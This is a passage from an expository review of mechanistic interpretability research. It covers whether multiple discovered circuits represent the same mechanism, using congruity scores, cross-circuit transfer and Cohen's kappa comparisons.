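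Another defence is to restrict the map. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats such restrictions as part of the definition of a valid abstraction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable, and describes a stricter definition in which each variable has its own block of the network. But separate blocks offer little protection if a powerful map can rearrange the activations first. Allowing only linear maps prevents this but may miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no general rule for balancing a map's simplicity against its accuracy.

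### Comparing all the implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask instead whether two networks share an explanation, which they try to determine without knowing what it is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their approximate test has three steps:

1. Make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave the interpretation unchanged.
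2. Check whether each network's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of the other network. Similarity means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Each yes scores 1, so a round scores 0, 1 or 2.
3. Repeat for $n$ rounds, add up the scores to get $s$, and calculate $1 - |s/n - 1|$.

If the networks are interchangeable, each check should come out yes about half the time, so $s/n$ and the final score, called congruity, are both about 1. If a network always resembles its own variant more, $s/n$ is 2 and congruity is 0.

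Sun and Toneva tried this on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Variants of the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs. The test can therefore distinguish algorithms that give nearly identical answers and show, to some extent, how much they differ.

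But this definition only partly avoids the earlier problems. In trained networks, making variants requires knowing which components are outside the circuit. In the XOR network, someone who had chosen the first circuit would alter $h_3$ and $h_4$, but $h_1$ and $h_2$ if they had chosen the second. The definition also depends on which maps count as valid. Sun and Toneva note that if all maps are allowed, an interpretation can have so many implementations that equivalence is not very informative.

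### Whether the differences matter

These results make it hard to argue that a circuit is *the* mechanism just because it passed its tests. Méloux and colleagues consider a more relaxed view, in which several explanations are acceptable if each helps people predict or control the network. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

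In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) offer evidence that different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involves copying a sequence, using common words in some prompts and rare ones in others. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Swapping activations between common and rare words also worked. To check that their method could detect different mechanisms, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the method detected the difference.

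Mahale replies that the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* are not interchangeable in this way. Whether one circuit got a sentence right barely predicted whether another would (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement). This is unsurprising for the smallest circuits, which were right only about 51% of the time. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest, which were about 95% accurate, so their mistakes fell on different sentences. The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs with a fixed search method, while Mahale changed the method.

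Whether having several explanations is harmless therefore depends on which interventions matter. Either circuit is enough to predict the XOR network's answers. But deleting only one would not disable XOR, because the other would still give the right answer.
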